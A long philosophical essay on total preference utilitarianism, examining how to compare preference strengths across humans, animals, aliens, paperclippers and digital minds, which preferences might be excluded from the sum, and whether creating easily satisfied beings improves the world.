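The preferences of aliens and artificial minds would be even harder to compare with ours than those of animals. Humans and pigs have related nervous systems and a common ancestor, which gives us some reason to think that similar behaviour goes with similar feelings. An alien or a silicon mind might share neither with us. It might be able to describe its feelings, which a pig can't, but we would have to decide whether to believe it and whether it means the same thing by "unbearable" as we do.

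Researchers have nevertheless begun to ask questions that make sense only if human and digital capacities for welfare can be compared. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) describes a 2025 survey by Caviola and Saad, who asked experts to imagine that the first digital mind had been created and to estimate how many years it would take for all digital minds together to match the capacity for welfare of a thousand, a million, a billion or a trillion humans.

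Even a perfect measure of feeling might miss some preferences. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* mentions the possibility of digital minds with strong desires but few or no conscious experiences. A paperclipper might give up everything else to make paperclips and feel nothing. Its preference would have no weight if we measured only feelings, but it would be very strong if we measured what the paperclipper was willing to sacrifice.

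We could instead compare preferences by counting neurons. Tomasik worries that if we don't adjust for what different brains can do, plants and bacteria might dominate the sum, but he is unsure how large the adjustment should be. Neurons are easier to count than feelings, but an animal with more of them doesn't necessarily want things more strongly. It might use the extra neurons to see better or control a bigger body. Artificial minds may have no neurons, and if we counted their electronic parts, the same program would gain moral weight when someone moved it to a computer with more parts.

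### Paying and bargaining

Economists often measure preferences by willingness to pay. If Maria would give up five units of energy for gardens and a paperclipper would give up seven to prevent them, the paperclipper's preference counts as stronger by this measure. The usual objection is that rich people can pay more. Tomasik imagines an unempathic billionaire who walks past a homeless girl without a coat. She can't outbid him for the money he might spend on his yacht, but it would be unreasonable to conclude that $5 matters more to him than to her.

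Giving everyone the same wealth wouldn't solve the problem. Maria needs food, wants to see her friends and likes music, so she can spend only part of her wealth on gardens. The paperclipper wants nothing but clips, so it can spend everything on them and would outbid her even if it cared very little about them.

Caradonna and Raines offer a more general version of the economists' idea. They look for a change to the world that can serve as a common unit of utility for everyone. Suppose each being values every extra unit of energy equally, however much it already has. Energy can then be the unit. If Maria is indifferent between gardens and five more units of energy, gardens are worth 5 to her. The change can be more complicated than adding a physical good, but adding t units of it must raise everyone's utility by t.

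A shared unit doesn't always exist. It has to be something that everyone wants more of, so there is none if every change that pleases one being displeases another. Chris and Dorothy have none if they care only about domino towers. Maria and a paperclipper have none if they care only about how to divide a fixed amount of matter and already use all of it, but they might have one if there were unclaimed matter they could both use.

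Several units may also be possible, and they may give different rankings. Caradonna and Raines find that adding up utilities as Harsanyi did, relative utilitarianism and the Nash bargaining solution can all be ways of adding up comparable utilities, with different units. When beings' preferences over gambles are varied enough, every ranking that adds up comparable utilities uses one of these methods or a simple combination of them. This narrows the choice considerably, but the choice that remains still matters a lot. When the paperclippers had linear preferences and shared an aim, adding up utilities gave the human nothing, while the Nash solution gave them one part in 10,000.

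Caradonna and Raines say that we need further economic or moral considerations to choose a unit, and they don't claim that their comparisons measure what anyone feels. An extra unit of energy might save one being's life but only give another a slightly warmer bath. Using energy as the unit makes the sum consistent, but it doesn't show that these benefits are equally important.

The Nash solution does not need a common scale. Because it adds logarithms, multiplying Maria's utilities by 1,000 adds ln 1,000 to the score of every outcome and leaves their ranking unchanged. But using it requires knowing what each side would get without an agreement, which usually depends on how much power each has.

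Tomasik rejects weighting minds by bargaining power because it neglects the powerless. He is still somewhat tempted by it, because the other ways of weighting minds seem hard and arbitrary.

### When tiny weights add up

Even if we could measure strength and found that a human's preferences were much stronger than an insect's, insects' preferences might still outweigh ours in total. Sebo (2023), in *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, argues that utilitarians should give priority to insects over humans if insects have more welfare in total and all else is equal. He assumes that pleasure and pain are what matter, and that beings with larger brains and longer lives tend to have a greater capacity for them. But the same reasoning applies to preferences, if small creatures have any.

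He cites an estimate that Earth has between 10²³ and 10²⁴ neurons. Most are in small land arthropods, fish and nematodes, which are microscopic worms with about 300 neurons each. Eight billion humans, with about 86 billion neurons each, together have roughly 7 × 10²⁰, which is less than 1 per cent of even the lower figure. So if we weighted preferences by neuron count, and all these animals had preferences, human preferences would already carry only a tiny share of the total weight.

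Sebo also considers microbes, which may well feel nothing. Suppose there is a one-in-a-billion chance that a microbe wants anything, and that if it does, its preferences are a billionth as strong as a human's. Its expected weight is then 10⁻¹⁸ of a human's, so a septillion (10²⁴) microbes would have the expected weight of a million humans. Sebo calls this kind of problem Pascal's bugging, after a thought experiment in which a mugger promises such an enormous reward that even a minuscule chance of getting it seems worth your money. He thinks AI systems could raise the same problem, since we can't rule out that they are sentient and there may one day be vast numbers of them.

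One could avoid this conclusion by ignoring tiny probabilities or by refusing to add up welfare, but Sebo would rather accept it in theory. In practice, he thinks utilitarians may have reason to put humans first for now, because we know little about how to improve an insect's life and because what happens to humanity will probably determine how many beings can live well in the distant future. The first reason gives little support for putting humans ahead of paperclippers, since we already know how to make the paperclips they want.

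The totals also depend on which beings we include, as in Tomasik's dispute with conservationists over wild animals. Suppose a thousand people want to preserve a forest and a thousand want just as strongly to shrink it, so the two sides tie. If we add a million animals that would be eaten alive there, each with a hundredth of a person's weight, the side for shrinking the forest wins by 11,000 to 1,000. Tomasik anticipates that conservationists might reply that nature itself has a preference to be left alone, strong enough to outweigh quintillions of suffering animals.

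Equal range and equal variance can't settle this dispute, because we have to decide whose preferences to include before we apply either rule. They could even make it worse, since if nematodes have preferences, both rules give each nematode as much weight as a human.

### Does this protect the human minority?

Suppose there is no fact about whether a human's preference is stronger than a paperclipper's. We could then call one outcome better than another only if someone preferred it and nobody preferred the other. A galaxy of gardens would be neither better nor worse than a galaxy of paperclips, nor equally good. The theory therefore wouldn't require a human ruler to make paperclips or give a paperclipper ruler any reason to stop making them.

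If we can't compare humans with each other either, the theory loses much of its point. If Tomasik's billionaire would rather keep his money than buy the girl a coat, we couldn't say that buying it would be better. Someone who wants to protect humans in this way must therefore argue that we can compare humans with each other but not with aliens. This is not unreasonable, since Harsanyi based his comparisons on the psychology that humans share. But the difference is probably one of degree, because some aliens might be quite like us, and humans don't all feel things the same way.

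Hausman draws a more drastic conclusion. According to Weintraub, he argues in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that equal range is the only way to compare preferences, that it is unfair, and that we should therefore stop identifying well-being with preference satisfaction. Weintraub thinks he fails to show that equal range is the only way. She also argues that if a theory of well-being must allow ethically acceptable comparisons, other plausible theories may fail too. A hedonist, for example, has to compare a human's pleasure with an alien's. A total preference utilitarian can avoid saying anything about well-being, but still needs to compare the strengths of preferences to get a total.

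Even a rough comparison of strengths may be enough to favour the majority. Suppose 9,999 paperclippers with a shared aim and one human all have linear preferences. All resources should then go to making paperclips, unless the human's preference is at least 9,999 times as strong as a paperclipper's. If we know only that it is between a thousandth as strong and a thousand times as strong, everything should still go to paperclips. If it could be up to a million times as strong, some of the possible comparisons favour the human, and the theory gives no definite answer. With ten million paperclippers, however, every comparison in this wider range would favour paperclips.

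Another problem with averaging over the possibilities is that the result can depend on whose preference we use as the unit. Suppose a paperclipper's preference is equally likely to be 100 times as strong as a human's or a hundredth as strong. If we give the human a strength of 1, the paperclipper's expected strength is about 50, so the paperclipper outweighs the human. If we give the paperclipper a strength of 1, the human's expected strength is about 50, and the result is reversed. But 9,999 paperclippers outweigh one human either way, by about 500,000 to 1 in human units and by 9,999 to about 50 in paperclipper units.

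## May some preferences be left out of the sum?

Even if we compare the strength of preferences only roughly, 9,999 paperclippers still outweigh one human. A defender of the human could object to what the paperclippers want, rather than to how strongly they want it or what kind of beings they are. Philosophers have proposed ignoring preferences about things outside one's own life, preferences for things that seem pointless, and preferences for others to suffer.

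These proposals can exclude some of a being's preferences and still count the rest. If a paperclipper wants more clips in the universe and also wants to avoid rusting, the sum might leave out its preference about clips but include the one about rust.

### The stranger who recovers

Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, imagines meeting a stranger with a disease thought to be fatal. He feels sympathy and strongly wants the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger later recovers without Parfit hearing of it. If every satisfied desire improved a person's life, this recovery would improve Parfit's life, which he finds implausible. He then considers a narrower view, the Success Theory, which counts only desires about one's own life.

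A paperclipper's preference for more clips is not self-regarding, because the paperclipper doesn't care whether it has any part in making them. If only self-regarding preferences count, 9,999 distant paperclippers add nothing to the case for making clips, and one human's preference for a warm house outweighs all of theirs.

But Parfit is asking what is good for a person, and the sum includes satisfied preferences whether or not satisfying them benefits anyone. So the example doesn't yet give a reason to leave his wish out of the sum.

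It is also hard to say which preferences are about one's own life. Parfit imagines himself in exile, unable to hear from his children. On the Success Theory, his life goes no worse if an avalanche kills one of them, but it does go worse if they fail because of mistakes he made in raising them, since he wanted to be a successful parent. Parfit argues that rephrasing his desire for his children to do well as a desire to be a person whose children do well doesn't really make it about his own life. Their doing well would change him only in the sense that a shaving cut today changes Confucius, by making it true that he once lived on a planet where someone later cut a cheek.

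Now suppose each alien wants to succeed as a maker of clips. That is a preference about its own life, so it counts. These aliens compete for material, and with square-root preferences the human gets one part in 10,000, the same share as each alien.

A single thing can also satisfy many self-regarding preferences. Suppose 9,999 aliens live near us, each wants to spend its life under a sky full of paperclips, and the same sky would satisfy them all. If everyone's preferences are linear and equally strong, the human gets nothing, just as when the paperclippers only wanted clips to exist. Ignoring world-regarding preferences would therefore protect us from distant paperclippers, but not from nearby aliens who want to live under paperclips.

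*Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* defends a stricter test of when satisfying a desire benefits someone. The person must be aware both that they want something and that they have it. A comforting lie doesn't pass, because nobody can be aware of something false. This test would exclude from the sum any clips that the distant paperclippers never hear about. But someone maximizing the total could make the clips and then send an honest message, so what we should do with the galaxy would depend on whether the message could reach them.

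Both restrictions exclude wishes that many people take seriously. Tomasik imagines a grandfather whose dying wish, which only you hear, is to leave his fortune to his favourite grandson. If you say nothing, some of the money will come to you, and you can give it to important charities. Tomasik finds the case difficult. He would think it wrong for others to ignore his own wishes about the world, so he leans towards respecting other people's wishes too.

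Parfit argues that if we accept that an exile's hopes count even when he will never learn what became of them, we can't deny the dead a claim on us just because they are dead, since death only guarantees that he won't learn. If Parfit is right and world-regarding preferences count, the preferences of paperclippers who died out a million years ago might still outweigh ours. That makes it more tempting to count only self-regarding preferences, but it also shows how much this restriction would leave out of the sum.

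### Does caring about others count someone twice?

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gives a different reason for the restriction. The Penguin Dictionary of Philosophy's *Preference* explains his distinction between personal preferences, which are about what I do or get, and external preferences, which are about what other people do or get. My wish to be rich should count, and so should yours, but my wish that you be poor should not, because you would then no longer count for one and only one.

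Suppose Ana and Ben both want the same flat, each with a strength of 10. Five of Ana's friends want her to have it, each with a strength of 1. The full sum favours Ana by 15 to 10, but Dworkin would call it a tie.

The full sum may not count anything twice, since each friend's wish is a separate fact about a separate person. But Ana's good fortune does enter the sum through both her own wish and her friends' wishes, and Ben loses because he is less popular. It is fair to object that this treats Ben unequally, though the addition contains no mistake. The objection would be much more serious if Ben's neighbours disliked his race.

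The addition does run into trouble when people want each other to be satisfied. Suppose Ana and Ben each get 1 from a good dinner and also gain half of whatever the other gains in total. Then

U(Ana) = 1 + ½U(Ben)
U(Ben) = 1 + ½U(Ana).

The solution is 2 each, so their two dinners count for as much as four eaten by people who care only about themselves. If each gains nine-tenths of what the other gains, the solution is 10 each. If each gains all of what the other gains, the equations have no solution, because U would have to equal 1 + U. We could avoid this by counting only what each of them gets directly from dinner.

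None of this gives us a reason to ignore paperclippers. A paperclipper wants clips, not the satisfaction of other paperclippers, so there is no feedback between their preferences. Its preference also isn't external by Dworkin's definition, since a heap of clips on a dead moon isn't something that anybody does or gets. To exclude it, we would have to exclude a much wider class of preferences than his argument supports.

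The Penguin Dictionary of Philosophy adds that critics doubt whether anyone can draw a clear line between the two kinds of preference. Dworkin saw part of this difficulty when writing about pornography. People who object to seeing it on display may dislike the pictures, their own interest in them, or the sort of neighbour who enjoys them, and he didn't think we could separate these motives well enough to count some and discard the rest. Tomasik doubts that there is a deep difference. Most of our preferences are for our own brains to be in one state rather than another, and he thinks a wish for a diary to stay unread differs from these mainly in how abstractly we describe what our nervous system is aiming at.

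### Wanting something without being drawn to it

In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Heathwood (2019) also rejects the restriction to self-regarding desires. If you deeply want your team to win, he thinks the victory is good for you, even though the desire isn't about you. A hedonist would count your pleasure in the victory, and he sees no reason for a desire theorist to be stricter.

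Heathwood makes a different distinction, between being disposed to bring something about and being genuinely attracted to it. In his example, you and a friend both crave the last slice of pizza. You pretend to be full and let your friend have it. You go on craving the slice all evening, but you would make the same choice again. In one sense you got what you most wanted. But only the pizza appealed to you, so Heathwood concludes that you acted against your own interest.

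The distinction also affects how we measure a desire's strength. Heathwood discusses a case from the philosopher Fred Feldman, in which Lois, a museum visitor, hears other visitors say how horrible it would be to be eaten by a dinosaur. She agrees, and so wants not to be eaten by one. If we measured her desires by what she would choose or pay, this would be one of her strongest that day. Yet she doesn't seem to gain anything from having it and getting what she wants. Heathwood measures a desire by how much its object appeals to the person, so he can ignore this one.

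Using Heathwood's distinction to decide which preferences count would remove some strange ones from the sum. Tomasik's Chris builds domino towers because he thinks he must, and his preference would count only if the towers also appealed to him. Tomasik also describes a pig whose single overriding desire is to be tortured. The desire persists through the agony but has no feeling behind it, so it would presumably be excluded too. But the preferences of 9,999 paperclippers who long for clips would still count in full.

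If we counted only attractions, we would ignore people's considered choices. A helper who did this would give you the slice of pizza you had just turned down if you craved it more than your friend did. Heathwood doesn't recommend this, because his theory is about what benefits people, and a helper can accept it without ignoring everything else they want.

### Overriding Sally and Bob

Carlsmith thinks something similar happens whenever a helper replaces what people want overall with only some of their wants. In his example, Bob mostly wants pleasure for Sally, and both would prefer nine units of pleasure for her to five for each of them. To add numbers to his example, suppose Bob wants each unit of his own pleasure as strongly as Sally wants each unit of hers, and wants Sally's pleasure twice as strongly as his own.

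| Preference | Five units each | Nine units for Sally |
|---|---|---|
| Sally's, about her own pleasure | 5 | 9 |
| Bob's, about his own pleasure | 5 | 0 |
| Bob's, about Sally's pleasure | 10 | 18 |
| Total of all preferences | 20 | 27 |
| Total of self-regarding preferences | 10 | 9 |

Sally prefers the second option by 9 to 5, and Bob prefers it by 18 to 15. But if we ignore Bob's preference about Sally, the even split wins by 10 to 9. A helper acting for their sake would then choose an outcome that neither of them wants.

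This exclusion conflicts with a premise of most versions of Harsanyi's theorem, that if some beings prefer one option and nobody prefers the other, the one they prefer is better. A defender of the exclusion could apply the theorem only to each being's preferences about its own life. But much of the premise's appeal came from the idea that we should give people what they want.

Making an exception when everyone agrees would let Bob and Sally have the split they both want, but a third person could block it. Suppose Carol has a faint preference for the even split, and nothing else in her life depends on the choice. Not everyone agrees now, so the helper goes back to dividing the pleasure equally. Carol's preference would decide the matter, even though it is the kind that the rule is supposed to ignore.

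The same thing could happen in a galaxy inhabited only by paperclippers. Suppose they all want clips above everything else, but also weakly prefer not to rust. A helper who counted only self-regarding preferences would use the spare metal to build them dry sheds instead of clips. All the paperclippers would be dismayed, and nobody else would be there to benefit.

Carlsmith thinks his objection is stronger if there are no facts about value independent of what beings want. A moral realist who insists on giving Bob five units can at least claim to know what is good for him. Without such facts, the helper resembles someone who plants apple trees for farmers who would rather have cherries. Carlsmith still accepts imposing our own idea of a good life to some extent. He thinks this is less bad than serving every preference in the universe, though he would go a long way towards helping others on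 their own terms.

### Tennis balls and blades of grass

Perhaps the helper should respect Bob's devotion to Sally but ignore the wish for paperclips, because Sally's pleasure is worth wanting and paperclips aren't. Carlsmith gives two examples of wants that seem worthless. One man wants the number of tennis balls in a distant box to be even, though he will never know how many there are. Another wants to count the blades of grass in his backyard again and again, and gets no pleasure from it.

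Parfit discusses a version of the second case, from John Rawls, in which the grass-counter knows he could make great progress in a useful part of applied mathematics but would still rather count grass. His preference is about his own life, so it passes the Success Theory's test, and counting grass could be the better life for him. The other man's preference about tennis balls fails the test. Whether a preference is about one's own life is therefore a poor guide to whether it is pointless.

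Carlsmith would happily add a tennis ball to the box. He pictures the man hoping, praying and weeping over it, and says he would feel sympathy, not just a willingness to do a small favour. He reminds himself that aliens might find some of the things he likes silly. But he leaves open whether he would give up as much to add the ball as to help someone flourish in a more ordinary way.

One way to identify pointless preferences is to ask whether the being itself sees any appeal in what it pursues. Heathwood recalls Warren Quinn's example of a man in a strange state that makes him turn on any radio he finds switched off. Quinn can't see how this state gives the man any reason to turn on radios. This test would let us exclude the radio man's preference without judging the value of radios, but it would still include the preferences of the weeping tennis-ball man and any paperclipper that loves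 clips.

A more demanding test would count an odd desire only if its owner could explain to others what is attractive about its object. The result would depend on who the others are. A paperclipper might describe the gleam of the steel and fail to interest a human, but if the human tried to explain gardens to 9,999 paperclippers, none of them would see the point. The test would exclude the human's preference if most beings had to understand the explanation, and would simply favour human values if only humans had to.

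A moral realist can say that some things are worth wanting regardless of anyone's point of view. Parfit describes objective list theories, on which goods such as knowledge and the awareness of true beauty are good for people whether or not they want them. On a theory like this, the grass-counter and the paperclipper are both missing something good. This gives a principled reason to exclude their preferences, but it no longer treats satisfying preferences as the only thing that matters.

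Even then, excluding pointless preferences would stop only some majorities. Suppose 9,999 aliens want only for the galaxy to contain as many string quartets as possible. Hardly anyone would call music pointless. If their preferences are linear, so that each additional quartet matters to them as much as the last, and they all share this aim, then every resource should still go to quartets. The human who wants a garden, a family and an occasional quiet evening gets none of these.

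A milder proposal would discount pointless preferences instead of excluding them. Suppose each paperclipper's preference counts for a fraction d of its strength. The human outweighs them only if

9,999d < 1,

so d has to be below about one ten-thousandth. Counting clips at half weight, or even a hundredth, changes nothing when preferences are linear. Counting them at a ten-thousandth protects the human until a few more paperclippers turn up. We might still add the tennis ball to the box at any of these discounts, if it cost nobody anything. So our willingness to do small favours for strange beings doesn't tell us which discount to use when the favours are large.

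### One fanatic, or a million sadists

People are usually more confident about excluding cruel preferences. Yet Hare admitted that his theory would require satisfying a Nazi's preferences if they were intense enough, though he said that nobody was likely to meet such a Nazi.

His reply also depended on separating two levels of moral thinking. In daily life we need simple, firm principles, such as a ban on persecution, because people who calculate case by case make mistakes and deceive themselves. We use more careful reasoning, with all the facts available, to test these principles and settle conflicts between them. Hare thought our horror at the fanatic came from principles suited to the real world, so it was a poor guide to a far-fetched case in which the facts were quite different.

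This is a good argument for keeping the ban in practice, but anyone who makes it concedes that the fanatic would win if he existed. Parfit considers a similar defence of theories on which a person's good depends on their informed desires. Such a theory gives the wrong answer about some imagined people, but its defender says that no real person has their desires. Parfit finds this inadequate, because anyone who agrees that the imagined cases are counterexamples has abandoned the theory.

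The sum doesn't need a single fanatic with a superhuman desire. Carlsmith imagines a great many sadists spread across the universe, all obsessed with there being suffering in one patch of desert. They will never see the place or find out what happens there. Suppose the victim's preference not to suffer has a strength of 1,000,000, and each sadist's preference has a strength of 1. With n sadists, making the victim suffer gives the higher total if

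n × 1 > 1,000,000.

Each sadist's desire for the suffering is only a millionth as strong as the victim's desire to avoid it. The two outcomes therefore tie with exactly a million sadists, and with one more, the theory implies that the suffering is better. If the victim's desire were a thousand times stronger, it would take more than a billion sadists to outweigh it.

The normalisation rules make this worse. If the only choice is whether the victim suffers, they amount to a majority vote, so two sadists can outvote the victim.

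Now suppose nobody lives in the desert. A conservationist wants it to stay sand, with a preference of strength 1,000,000, and distant paperclippers want it turned into clips, each with a preference of strength 1. The result again changes at 1,000,001 paperclippers, when their combined strength first exceeds the conservationist's.

If each of n beings wants something with strength w and one being opposes it with strength W, the many win when nw > W. This holds whether W measures a victim's wish not to suffer or a conservationist's wish to preserve a desert. If we think the sadists should lose however many there are, but the paperclippers should win once there are enough of them, something other than the strength of preferences must explain the difference. We might say that suffering is bad in a way that disappointment about a desert is not, or that nobody has a claim to our help in hurting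 others. Both answers rely on a value other than satisfying preferences.

### Malice and harm

In his chapter of the volume edited by Sen and Williams, Harsanyi excludes antisocial preferences, such as those arising from sadism, envy, resentment and malice, from the sum. He bases our moral commitments to other people on general goodwill, and argues that no amount of goodwill towards one person can oblige us to help that person hurt someone else out of spite. In his view, a sadist still belongs to the moral community, but the sadist's hostile preferences don't count.

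Harsanyi can leave some preferences out of the sum and still hold that a person's own wants are the final test of what is good for them. Parfit imagines a fully informed man who would most like to spend his life secretly causing as much pain as he can. On the Success Theory, that life would be best *for him*. Harsanyi could agree and still deny that this gives the rest of us any reason to help him live it.

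Ignoring world-regarding preferences wouldn't exclude the man's preference, which is about his own life, or the preferences of 1,000,001 sadists who wanted to watch. Excluding every sort of sadistic preference would therefore require a separate ban on malicious ones.

But a ban on malicious preferences doesn't exclude those of paperclippers, who wish nobody harm. It doesn't always protect victims either. Suppose 1,000,001 aliens want a tower in the desert, and building it would cause one person as much suffering as the sadists wanted. The aliens would prefer a painless method, but there isn't one. Their preferences aren't malicious, so they stay in the sum, and the person still suffers.

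| Linear preferences, and enough beings to win the full sum | If only self-regarding preferences count | If malicious preferences don't count |
|---|---|---|
| Distant paperclippers | They lose | They win |
| Neighbours who want to live under a sky of clips | They win | They win |
| Sadists who will never see the desert | They lose | They lose |
| Sadists who want to watch | They win | They lose |
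| Distant aliens who want a tower that causes suffering | They lose | They win |

Using both exclusions together would stop everyone in the table except the neighbours. It would also silence Bob, the dying grandfather and the conservationist.

Carlsmith objects that excluding sadists is arbitrary for someone who became a preference utilitarian to stop imposing their own will on others. Sadists have preferences too, and deciding that theirs don't count imposes our will on them. This objection seems right, and it is most damaging to someone who claims that adding up preferences lets us avoid having values of our own. It is less damaging to Harsanyi, who openly relies on goodwill as well as preferences.

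The political theorist Robert Goodin used the term "laundering preferences" for cleaning up people's wants before we add them. He distinguished filters on what goes into the sum from filters on what comes out of it. A right not to be tortured is a filter on what comes out, so we could count every sadist's preference and still forbid the torture. The right would protect the victim of the tower as well as the victim of the sadists, because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. But we can't work out from the sum which rights to recognise, or why the victim has a right when the conservationist perhaps has none.

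A neater approach would leave out preferences that their holders would rather not have. Many drug addicts wish they didn't crave the drug, and Tomasik suggests that such wishes about our own wants could often override those wants. Parfit warns against ignoring every desire that someone would prefer not to have. A person in great pain very strongly wants to be out of that state, and would prefer not to have this desire, since without it the state would not be painful. If we ignored that desire, we would have to conclude, absurdly, that great pain can't be bad for them. The proposal also fails to exclude the preferences of sadists who are content to be sadists.

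### What would the sadists want if they knew more?

Total preference utilitarianism, as defined here, already counts idealised preferences. Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, reports an apparent consensus among desire theorists that well-being depends on what a person would want in certain hypothetical conditions, not on what they actually want. Perhaps no sadist would still want others to suffer after learning enough about their suffering and thinking carefully.

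This is plausible for some human sadists, who may believe lies about their victims or may never have properly imagined what the victims go through. Tomasik thinks most preferences that appear perverse probably just haven't been idealised. But his tortured pig isn't mistaken about anything, and its desire grows stronger during the torture. Parfit likewise stipulates that his grass-counter and his man who wants to cause pain know all the relevant facts, so more information wouldn't change what any of the three wants.

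Henry Sidgwick ran into this difficulty in the nineteenth century. He considered and rejected the view that a person's good is what they would want with perfect foresight. That view involves no judgement about what is worth wanting. As Parfit explains, Sidgwick instead defined a person's good as what they would desire if their desires were "in harmony with reason". We can exclude cruelty on this second view, but only because we have assumed that some things are worth wanting and others aren't.

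A preference utilitarian who idealises preferences faces the same choice. If idealising means correcting only beliefs and reasoning, a sadist might keep his cruel preferences. If it also means correcting aims, someone has to decide which aims are correct. Some way of idealising might remove every cruel preference, but choosing it for that reason would amount to excluding those preferences directly.

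The hope that reflection will make sadists kinder also draws on experience with humans, who usually have some sympathy to begin with. Vividly imagining a victim's pain can strengthen that sympathy. An alien with no sympathy might imagine the pain just as vividly and want more of it. A paperclipper might reflect for a thousand years and still want paperclips, changing only its view of the best shape for them. We could expect these beings to end up agreeing with us only if we assumed that all minds reach the same values by reasoning or that aliens start with values close to ours. Carlsmith assumes that he and the paperclippers would still value different things however long they reflected.

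Partial agreement might not be enough. Suppose there are ten billion sadists and reflection would cure 99.9 per cent of them. The remaining ten million would still outweigh a victim whose preference has a strength of 1,000,000, unless enough of the cured ones came to oppose the suffering. Even if all minds converged, they might not converge on what humans now value. After enough reflection, we might be the ones who changed our minds and no longer objected to the paperclips.

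## Does creating easily satisfied beings make the world better?

The examples so far have assumed that the paperclippers and sadists exist regardless of what anyone does. But someone could also create such a majority. A total preference utilitarian could try to raise the total by giving existing beings more of what they want, or by creating new beings whose wants are easy to satisfy. A being whose only wish is for one switch to be on is far easier to satisfy than a human. If its satisfied wish adds to the total, perhaps we should make as many of these beings as we can.

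### Rainforests and arithmetic

Some people want the rainforest to survive for its own sake. Rabinowicz (1996), in *Värde grundat på preferens*, asks what a preference utilitarian should call good if the forest does survive. One answer is the fact that these people get what they want. Another is the forest's survival itself, which is good because they want it.

*Value Based on Preferences* (Rabinowicz and Österberg 1996) sets out both readings. Österberg defends the satisfaction version, on which satisfied preferences are good in themselves, while Rabinowicz defends the object version, on which the things that beings prefer are good.

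The difference is easy to miss here because the forest survives exactly when these people get what they want. It becomes clear when we can add preferences. Tomasik imagines giving everyone an extra preference that 2 + 2 = 4. If eight billion people acquire this preference with a strength of 1, the satisfaction version implies that the world has improved by eight billion units. On the object version, nothing has improved, since 2 + 2 would have equaled 4 anyway and nobody had wanted it before. Tomasik adds that new preferences could even do harm, because they don't help to bring about what people already wanted. For example, people who start caring about arithmetic might neglect the rainforest.

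In the formula V(x) = Σ wᵢsᵢ(x), the satisfaction version sums over the preferences of whichever beings exist in outcome x, so creating more beings adds terms to the sum. The object version uses the same set of preferences to judge every outcome. If nobody's existence or preferences depend on what we do, both versions use the same preferences and rank outcomes the same way.

### Ten humans or 100,000 switches

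Suppose we have a budget of 100 to spend on creating new beings. A human life costs 10 and produces 50 units of preference satisfaction. A tiny mind whose only preference is for one bit (the smallest unit of computer memory) to be switched on costs 0.001, including the bit, and produces 0.01 units.

The budget is enough for ten humans, with a total of 10 × 50 = 500, or for 100,000 tiny minds, with a total of 100,000 × 0.01 = 1,000. A tiny mind adds a five-thousandth as much to the total as a human but uses a ten-thousandth as much of the budget. Each unit of budget moved from humans to tiny minds therefore raises the total by 5, however many units have already been moved. Under the satisfaction version, it is best to use the whole budget for tiny minds and create no humans.

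These numbers are invented, and the comparison would favor the humans if a tiny mind used more than 0.002 units of resources or yielded less than 0.005 units of satisfaction. Perhaps a mind that simple can't want anything strongly enough, or perhaps it has to be conscious to count and would then need much more resources. But a designer could keep looking for minds that use fewer resources or want their bits switched on more strongly, and would have much less room to redesign humans. The designer could also make all 100,000 minds want the same bit switched on, so that one bit would satisfy them all.

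The satisfaction version gives little reason to create paperclippers, because satisfying them takes a lot of resources. It gives more reason to create beings who want what the world already contains. Carlsmith pictures zillions of tiny, unconscious agents that want a single bit to be on or two plus two to equal four, though he admits that this is far from the most sympathetic picture of the view. A hedonist might similarly fill the universe with tiny pleasures, but Carlsmith expects most people to find the preference version even less appealing, since someone would at least be enjoying the pleasures.

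Under the object version, the value of creating new beings depends on what existing beings want, not on how satisfied the new beings would be. If existing beings want descendants, or a future with music in it, that is a reason to create humans. If they would rather have the tiny minds, creating those is better. If they don't care either way, creating ten flourishing humans is no better than leaving the budget unspent.

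### Is a satisfied preference better than none?

In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, Fehige (1998) argues for what he calls antifrustrationism, the view that, other things being equal, having a satisfied preference and having no preference are equally good. Tomasik quotes his slogan that "we have obligations to make preferrers satisfied, but no obligations to make satisfied preferrers".

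Zinke's *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* quotes a case of Parfit's that makes this view attractive. Parfit offers to improve your life by injecting you with an addictive drug. You will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection, and he will give you all the drug you need. Suppose the injections are neither pleasant nor painful. You would have a very strong, fully satisfied desire every day, but most people wouldn't thank him. Giving you a need and then meeting it seems no better than leaving you alone.

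An anti-frustrationist looks for the outcome with the least frustration,

F(x) = Σ wᵢ(1 − sᵢ(x)),

where 1 − sᵢ(x) is how far a being falls short of getting everything it wants. Adding V and F gives Σ wᵢ, the combined strength of all the preferences. If the same preferences exist in every outcome, this sum is fixed, so the outcome with the most satisfaction also has the least frustration. The two goals conflict only when our choices affect which preferences exist.

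To apply this to the budget, we need to know the strength of the humans' frustrated preferences. Suppose each human has preferences with a combined strength of 60 units, of which 50 are satisfied and 10 frustrated. The tiny minds get everything they want.

| How we spend the budget | New beings | Satisfaction | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lives | 10 | 500 | 100 |
| Tiny minds | 100,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
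| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Anti-frustrationism gives us no reason to build the tiny minds, since building them is no better than building nothing. But it ranks humans last, because they are the only beings in the table who would ever be disappointed. If we had to spend the budget on one or the other, an anti-frustrationist would choose the tiny minds too.

Anti-frustrationism counts most strongly against creating beings that can never have enough. A paperclipper that always wants another clip always has a frustrated preference, so on this view creating one makes the world worse, however many clips it gets.

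The best-known difficulty for anti-frustrationism is that it implies an empty world is better than a nearly perfect one. Carlsmith's example is a utopia with a single papercut. Such a utopia might have a billion people, each with preferences of total strength 1,000, all satisfied except one person's preference, of strength 1, not to get a papercut. Total satisfaction is then one unit short of a trillion, but anti-frustrationism counts only frustration, which is 1 in the utopia and 0 in an empty world, so it ranks the empty world higher.

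An anti-frustrationist can reply that this is no reason to empty a world that already has people in it. Those people want to go on living, and many of them want their children and grandchildren to live well, so ending the world would frustrate many strong preferences. This reply works for any world much like ours, but not if we are choosing between whole worlds from the start, or if a last generation has stopped caring whether anyone comes after it. In those cases, anti-frustrationism implies that a trillion units of satisfaction could not outweigh one papercut.

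Giving any credit for new satisfied preferences, however small, still makes it worth building the tiny minds. If, as a compromise, such preferences counted at a tenth of their strength, the utopia would easily beat the empty world. But the tiny minds would score 100, while the humans would score 50 for satisfaction minus 100 for frustration, or −50.

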